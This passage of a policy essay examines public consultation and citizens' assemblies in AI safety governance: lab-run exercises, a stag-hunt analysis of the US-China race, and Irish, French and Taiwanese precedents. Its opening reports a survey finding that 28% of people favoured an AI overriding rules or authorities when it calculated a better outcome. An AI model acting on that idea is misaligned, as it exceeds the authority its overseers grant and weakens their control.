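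The Collective Intelligence Project's international surveys may have come closest to affecting safety tests. The project's *Democracy and AI* claims that the UK and US AI safety institutes were among the partners that used its Global Dialogues to question their assumptions and "shape evaluation agendas". This is the project's own claim, and it does not name a test that changed. One finding was that 28% of participants thought an AI system should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome. An evaluator might reasonably conclude that some users would not object to a model exceeding its authority.

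### The same questions for each exercise

| Exercise | Who set the agenda | Main subject | Who received the answers | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | A chatbot's principles | Anthropic, with no duty to reply | An experimental model and one principle for Claude 3 |
| Democratic Inputs, 2023 | OpenAI | Ways to consult the public | OpenAI, with no duty to reply | More research on consultation |
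| Model Spec exercise, 2025 | OpenAI | Answers to sensitive prompts | OpenAI, which published a response | Some updates to the Spec |
| Stanford forums, 2023–2025 | Meta, later with other companies, and Stanford | Chatbots and agents | The companies, with no duty to reply | Hard to trace |
| Taiwan, 2024 | The digital ministry | Scams and false information | The digital ministry | Probably parts of a fraud law |
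| Belgium, 2024 | The Belgian government | AI in European life | Ministers | Nothing in the AI Act's main terms |
| UK citizens' juries, 2019 | A regulator and researchers | Accuracy or explanation | The regulator | Official guidance |
| EU panel on democratic resilience | The European Commission | Democracy, including AI | The Commission, which promised to use them | Too early to tell |

Catastrophic risk was not the main subject of any of these exercises, and none considered whether to release a model. The public bodies had no authority over a particular release, but the developers did. The developers could have asked participants, for instance, how likely a disaster would have to be before a developer should hold a model back. Their safety frameworks don't specify that threshold either.

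*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) suggests judging such efforts by how far an organisation uses a democratic process to make its decisions and by how good that process is. Stanford's forums do fairly well on quality, with random samples and outside checks on the briefing, but they made no decisions. Taiwan's assembly was also advisory, though the people who ran it could propose laws.

### The decisions that consultation has not reached

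Critics such as Claudia Chwalisz of DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, say developers have let the public influence how models talk while keeping the larger decisions for themselves. In *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*, she argues that labs set the agenda for public deliberations, often leave key questions off it, and aren't bound by the results. She asks whether such a process can provide democratic oversight of the lab that commissioned it, or whether it mainly makes the lab look legitimate.

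The Odyssean Institute is blunter, and compares OpenAI's programme to "market research masquerading as a public good". The criticism has some merit. Even *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026), which supports consultation, lists higher adoption of AI among the benefits. A company that learns which safeguards would persuade people to trust an agent with their bank account has learned how to sell more agents. Those safeguards may also make the agents safer, so the commercial motive doesn't make the findings worthless.

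*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, raises a different worry about documents like Claude's constitution. The more thorough the document, the more it seems to have settled questions that should stay open to the public. Its example is whether the military should use AI to pick bombing targets, which the article treats as a matter for legislatures and treaties.

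The record mostly supports the critics. Public exercises added a principle to Claude 3 and some amendments to OpenAI's Model Spec, but none is known to have delayed, stopped or permitted the training or release of a frontier model. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic put off a training run in autumn 2026, they cited alignment and security. But companies rarely publish their full reasoning for a release, so a small public influence could have gone unrecorded.

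OpenAI calls its 2025 exercise an early experiment and says it needs more deliberation and expert advice before making more consequential changes. It accepts that people judged single answers without weighing wider effects, and that a heavily automated process might not seem legitimate. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents public feedback as part of keeping humanity in control of how AI behaves. Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) describes the forums as a complement to advice from experts and others, and Meta never claimed to be handing over decisions. Anthropic called its own results "very preliminary" in 2023.

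Caution was a fair answer from developers in 2023, when nobody had tried much of this. It is less convincing three years later, because the exercises have grown larger and more professional but are no closer to the decisions that could cause a catastrophe. The developers have a stronger case on single releases. Decisions about these depend on confidential test results and may have to be made within days, so a thousand people who each rank a few chatbot answers can contribute little.

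Some critics of the companies don't want more consultation either. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, whom the Odyssean Institute quotes, argues that public participation in AI is expensive and the wrong remedy, and that making existing government bodies more democratic would be better. Taiwan's assembly and the British juries partly support his argument, because a ministry or a regulator could already use what people told it.

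## Which decisions about AI safety suit a citizens' assembly?

Citizens' assemblies are well suited to deciding how much risk people should accept and how companies and officials ought to behave, but poorly suited to decisions that depend on reading test results or must be made within days. In September 2026, Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, proposed a more ambitious role, in which a global assembly would help the United States and China slow the race to build more powerful AI.

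### The race as a stag hunt

Landemore and Tang's *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a race among American developers inside a larger race between the United States and China. American companies and officials' main argument against binding rules is that China will win if America slows down. A truce between the two countries would therefore remove the best excuse for the race among American developers.

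Landemore and Tang think the AI race is more like a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma, the game people often use to describe such races. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by racing whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, named after a story by Rousseau, a group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any hunter could leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, and then the stag would escape. Every hunter prefers the stag, but will settle for the hare if he doubts the others will stay. In AI, the stag is development slow enough to make safe, and the hare is the temporary lead a country gets by racing alone.

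The table gives invented scores for two countries, with A's score first. Higher is better.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both countries hold back, neither gains by breaking away, because its score would fall from 4 to 3. If both race, neither wants to slow down alone, because its score would fall from 2 to 0. Both situations are therefore stable, and trust determines which one the countries end up in. Let p be the chance, in A's view, that B will hold back:

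A's expected score from holding back = 4p

A's expected score from racing = 3p + 2(1 − p) = p + 2

Holding back is better for A only if p is above two-thirds. When p is 50%, A expects 2 from holding back and 2.5 from racing, so it races, even though it would prefer that both countries held back. If inspections raise p to 80%, A expects 3.2 from holding back and 2.8 from racing, so it holds back.

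Inspections can also reduce the harm to A if B cheats. If inspectors would catch B within weeks, A could start racing again before it fell far behind. Suppose this raises A's score from 0 to 1 when B cheats. A then needs to be only just over 50% confident that B will comply. But B has to make the same calculation about A, so both countries need to trust the inspections.

The argument holds only if racing alone is worth less than a joint slowdown. If a country expected racing alone to bring decades of dominance, worth 5 in the table, it would race even if it were sure its rival would hold back. That would be a prisoner's dilemma, which reliable information wouldn't solve without penalties for cheating.

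It is hard to tell which game the US and Chinese governments think they are playing. According to Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety*, Trump rejected new guardrails because he thought they would help China, and Chinese officials called Amodei's proposal to pace AI an American attempt to contain their country. A government in a stag hunt might say these things if it would cooperate but didn't trust the other side to. A government that hoped to win alone might say them too. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) are more hopeful in *Ahead of Beijing*. These American researchers and policy specialists discussed loss of control over AI with their counterparts in China that spring and came back arguing for collaboration, but they did not represent the US government.

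### Could an assembly be the witness?

Landemore and Tang argue that each side needs verification and a witness all parties believe. Embedded evaluators could provide some of this verification, but the labs appoint them and define the risk thresholds, so a rival government has little reason to trust the results. Landemore and Tang propose an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the labs and national governments.

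The assembly's independence would help, since the US would not trust a Chinese agency's report that China had slowed down, or vice versa. Members chosen by lot from around the world would not be selling a product or running for office. But they couldn't inspect data centres or detect secret training runs themselves, so they would have to rely on inspectors. A government that distrusted the inspectors would probably distrust the assembly too. Members from countries that punish dissent might also be afraid to contradict their own governments.

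An international agency with its own inspectors would probably be a better witness. Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries have proposed compulsory risk assessments before release and an agency to oversee frontier AI, according to IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*. A global assembly could recommend how much risk that agency should tolerate. The assembly's recommendation would be harder to dismiss as American policy than a proposal from the head of an American company.

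Governments would still be free to ignore the assembly. In an earlier essay, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore compares the global "constitution" for AI that she wants with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court can enforce the declaration, but governments and campaigners cite it, and violating it can damage a country's reputation. She thinks countries that refused to take part could also lose favourable access to chips and joint safety research. This threat might work on a country that imports its chips, but it would have little effect on the United States, whose companies design most advanced chips.

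### Values beforehand, review afterwards

Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, gives assemblies a smaller role. Xiyue thinks they are well suited to saying what society values and how much risk it will accept, and to reviewing later whether institutions acted legitimately. Neither task requires members to diagnose a fault or decide quickly.

Xiyue would not ask an assembly to work out what went wrong in a technical incident, because that takes speed and specialist knowledge, and the details may be dangerous to share. Choosing an emergency response is also a job for officials. But an assembly could meet before an emergency and recommend limits on what officials may do during it.

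This suggests a way of dividing four of the main decisions about AI safety:

| Decision | Citizens | Experts | Officials and legislators |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much catastrophic risk is acceptable? | Recommend a limit | Estimate the risks and the cost of each limit | Write the limit into law |
| Has a model crossed a threshold? | Say beforehand who gets the benefit of the doubt | Test the model and report the uncertainty | Enforce the consequences |
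| Should a company release the model? | Recommend conditions and review how officials apply them | Check the model against the conditions | Permit or block the release |
| What should happen in the first days after an incident? | Recommend limits on emergency powers, then review their use | Find the cause and contain the damage | Order a shutdown, warn those affected |

Landemore and Tang's proposal and Xiyue's both give citizens a large part in deciding how much risk is acceptable. A regulator could enforce their decision only if it were a risk tolerance that specified the probability and severity of harm, although experts might struggle to estimate very small probabilities.

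The two approaches differ more on whether a model has crossed a threshold. A global witness would have to tell rivals whether a developer had stayed within its limits. That is largely a question of fact, and by Xiyue's reasoning, specialists should answer it. But before the dispute over whether Anthropic had reached "dramatic acceleration", an assembly could have decided what the company must do if the evidence was ambiguous. For example, it might recommend that a company treat a threshold as crossed whenever the plausible range of results includes it.

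As with a legislature, it makes more sense for an assembly to recommend general conditions than to consider each release. A very capable open-weight model might be an exception, since nobody can reverse its release and it may be worth waiting several months for an assembly's opinion.

Officials can't wait for an assembly to meet after an incident, but advice it gave earlier could help. In the case of the Medicare breach, if Australians had already agreed that companies must notify victims within three days, even before they fully understand a breach, OpenAI would have had less excuse for taking 83 days. An assembly could also have reviewed the government's own 14-day delay in telling the public.

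### What Ireland and France suggest

Sceptics doubt that ordinary people can understand AI safety, and point to widespread mistakes about vaccines and nuclear power. The usual reply is that assembly members have time to learn and don't need to become experts. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 2016–18 put 99 people through five weekends of medical, legal and ethical evidence on abortion. In April 2017, 64% of them voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reason. Thirteen months later, 66% of voters chose to repeal the constitutional ban, so the assembly's conclusion evidently didn't seem bizarre to other citizens.

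But doctors know much more about pregnancy than anyone knows about whether a future AI model would deceive its makers. If the experts disagree about the facts, assembly members may side with the most confident speaker. This matters less if the assembly only has to decide how cautious to be while the experts disagree.

Organisers can also influence the result. For its Citizens' Convention on Climate in 2019, the French government asked 150 citizens how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030 in a spirit of social justice. They could choose the methods but not the target. A similar assembly on AI might choose safeguards but never discuss whether companies should build the systems at all. Selection can go wrong too. In 2018 the Irish organisers found that a recruiter had chosen seven replacement members through personal contacts instead of at random, though the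 recruitment took place after the vote on abortion.

Campaigners may also try to influence members. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, urges readers who join an AI assembly to coordinate with experts and point out common errors "on the pro-safety side". An industry group could give its supporters similar advice. Random selection keeps the number of such members small, and organisers can ask everyone to disclose outside help. Elected legislators also face lobbying, often from people with much more money.

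An assembly also can't see all the evidence, because some of it is dangerous to share or commercially secret. It could follow the example of American criminal trials, where jurors sometimes see classified evidence without a security clearance and the judge tells them not to disclose it. Leaks would be more likely from an AI assembly, which would be larger than a jury and might last for months. But members can discuss how much risk to accept without seeing dangerous details, such as how to make a pathogen. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle when they review an incident, because they need to know what the company knew.

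Slowness is harder to overcome. Ireland took 19 months from the assembly's first meeting to the abortion referendum, and France took 22 months from the climate convention's first session to the law that followed. Taiwan took only four months from its online assembly on scam advertisements to a law. By Tang's own figures, 85% of the 447 participants agreed on the proposed measures, which included making platforms liable for losses, and impersonation advertisements had fallen by 94% by 2025. The law may not explain the whole fall. Fraud is also an easier subject because almost everyone opposes it.

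Landemore accepts that there may not be time for a full global assembly on AI. She suggests three stages:

- Within months, companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta would use their chatbots to ask people around the world what AI should and should not do, and produce an interim draft.
- People would then discuss and correct the draft in live online groups, with AI facilitators.
- Local and national assemblies would follow, with referendums where possible, and a global assembly would approve, amend or replace the result.

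This would be faster, but developers would run the first stage, and their models would summarise the public's views of the developers. Landemore acknowledges that models aren't neutral, and wants later human discussion to correct them. Seven weeks after publishing this plan, she and Tang called for an assembly independent of the labs. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Micah Sifry and Aaron Maniam warn that online platforms can attract plenty of participation without giving people real influence.

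*Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay in favour of government by lot, suggests running several juries in parallel and using panels that can reconvene quickly. Choosing standards that stay relevant as models change, such as a limit on the yearly chance of mass deaths, would also help. A limit on computing power can become outdated when developers find more efficient methods.

The best-known example of a government disappointing a citizens' assembly is France's climate convention. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass its proposals on "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. The members made 149 proposals in June 2020, and he rejected three almost immediately. The 2021 climate law included weaker versions of others. In February 2021, members rated the government's handling of their work 3.3 out of 10 on average.

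Macron would have done better to promise to explain each rejection. An elected government must be able to refuse a recommendation that is too expensive or conflicts with other laws. But if it can refuse without explaining why, people will reasonably suspect that it only wanted the assembly's approval.

Some people worry that assemblies will take power from elected legislatures. *Does 21st Century Politics Still Need Politicians?* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2026) gives them some reason to, reporting Landemore's argument that citizens, not politicians, should be "calling the shots". Landemore also has practical experience of assemblies, having served on the governance committee of the French assembly on the end of life, as Chwalisz notes in *Politics Without Politicians*. If an assembly sets a reckless limit on AI risk, voters can't remove its members as they could remove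 legislators, because the members may have sat for only five weekends and gone home.

Ireland avoided this problem on abortion by sending the assembly's recommendations to a parliamentary committee, then to parliament and finally to voters. These extra steps matter because the public may not agree with what follows from an assembly. In March 2024, Irish voters heavily rejected two constitutional amendments on family and care, a subject on which another assembly had recommended changes. The government's wording differed from the assembly's, so this wasn't a direct vote on the assembly's work.

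### Linking an assembly to people with power

Governments have already tried several ways of linking an assembly to a legislature or regulator, though not for decisions about frontier AI.

| Design | Where it has been tried | A possible use for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to respond | Belgium's German-speaking community, since 2019 | Ministers must adopt a proposed risk limit or explain why not |
| Standing panel | Paris, since 2021 | A panel reviews the limit each year and examines serious incidents |
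| Mixed committee | Ireland, 2012–14, and Brussels, since 2021 | Citizens and legislators question AISI and developers together |
| Referendum | Ireland, on abortion | Voters decide on a ban or another very large change |
| Security-cleared members | Apparently nowhere | A few members check whether secret evidence supports a public claim |

In Belgium's German-speaking community, a permanent council of citizens chooses subjects for temporary assemblies. The parliament has to discuss the assemblies' recommendations and give reasons for rejecting any. A British law could require ministers to answer an assembly on frontier AI within two months, the same deadline they have for answering a Commons committee. This would fit the business committee's proposal that ministers set risk limits using AISI's evidence, because ministers would also have to explain any difference between their limits and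 the assembly's.

A standing panel could respond faster than a new assembly and would remember companies' earlier promises. The Paris assembly has 100 members who serve for a year, and in 2024 the city council adopted measures on homelessness that assembly members had helped to draft. Changing the membership regularly makes it harder for companies to build cosy relationships with members, but each new group needs time to learn.

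Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* describes an untried American version. A council of 100 people would serve for two years, after a three-month briefing on AI. It would select three constitutions for AI models from a pool that included documents from frontier labs, but would not write any itself. Choosing from finished documents would save time, but the people who supplied them would already have made many of the important choices.

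Legislators may take recommendations more seriously if they helped write them. Ireland's Constitutional Convention of 2012–14 had 33 politicians among its 100 members, and its work led to the referendum that legalised same-sex marriage. In Brussels, 15 legislators join 45 randomly selected residents in each committee, and the first committee considered 5G mobile networks. But confident politicians can dominate the discussion.

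Regulators could use assemblies too. Tang claims that Taiwan's digital ministry now consults the people affected by each category of AI risk and works with them to set the terms on which AI systems may enter the country. If it does this consistently, Taiwan has gone further than most countries in making public deliberation a normal part of AI regulation. But a national regulator can only control what companies do in its own market.

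A global assembly has no comparable legislature or regulator to report to. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, called for citizens to help govern AI. A global assembly on climate had already run as a pilot in 2021, and a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly began in New York in September 2024 with support from Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and others. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, expected it to start discussing AI in early 2026, but its latest round was on other subjects. Patel and Wilson both help to run or establish the assembly, so they have a stake in its success. They don't list the United States or China among its backers, and Landemore and Tang's plan would need both countries.

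Even a formal link to government may not last. Patel and Wilson praise the Danish Board of Technology for building public deliberation into national technology policy, but Denmark ended the board's core state funding in the early 2010s, and it had to continue as a private foundation. A law can protect an assembly from a minister who finds its advice inconvenient, but a later parliament can repeal the law.
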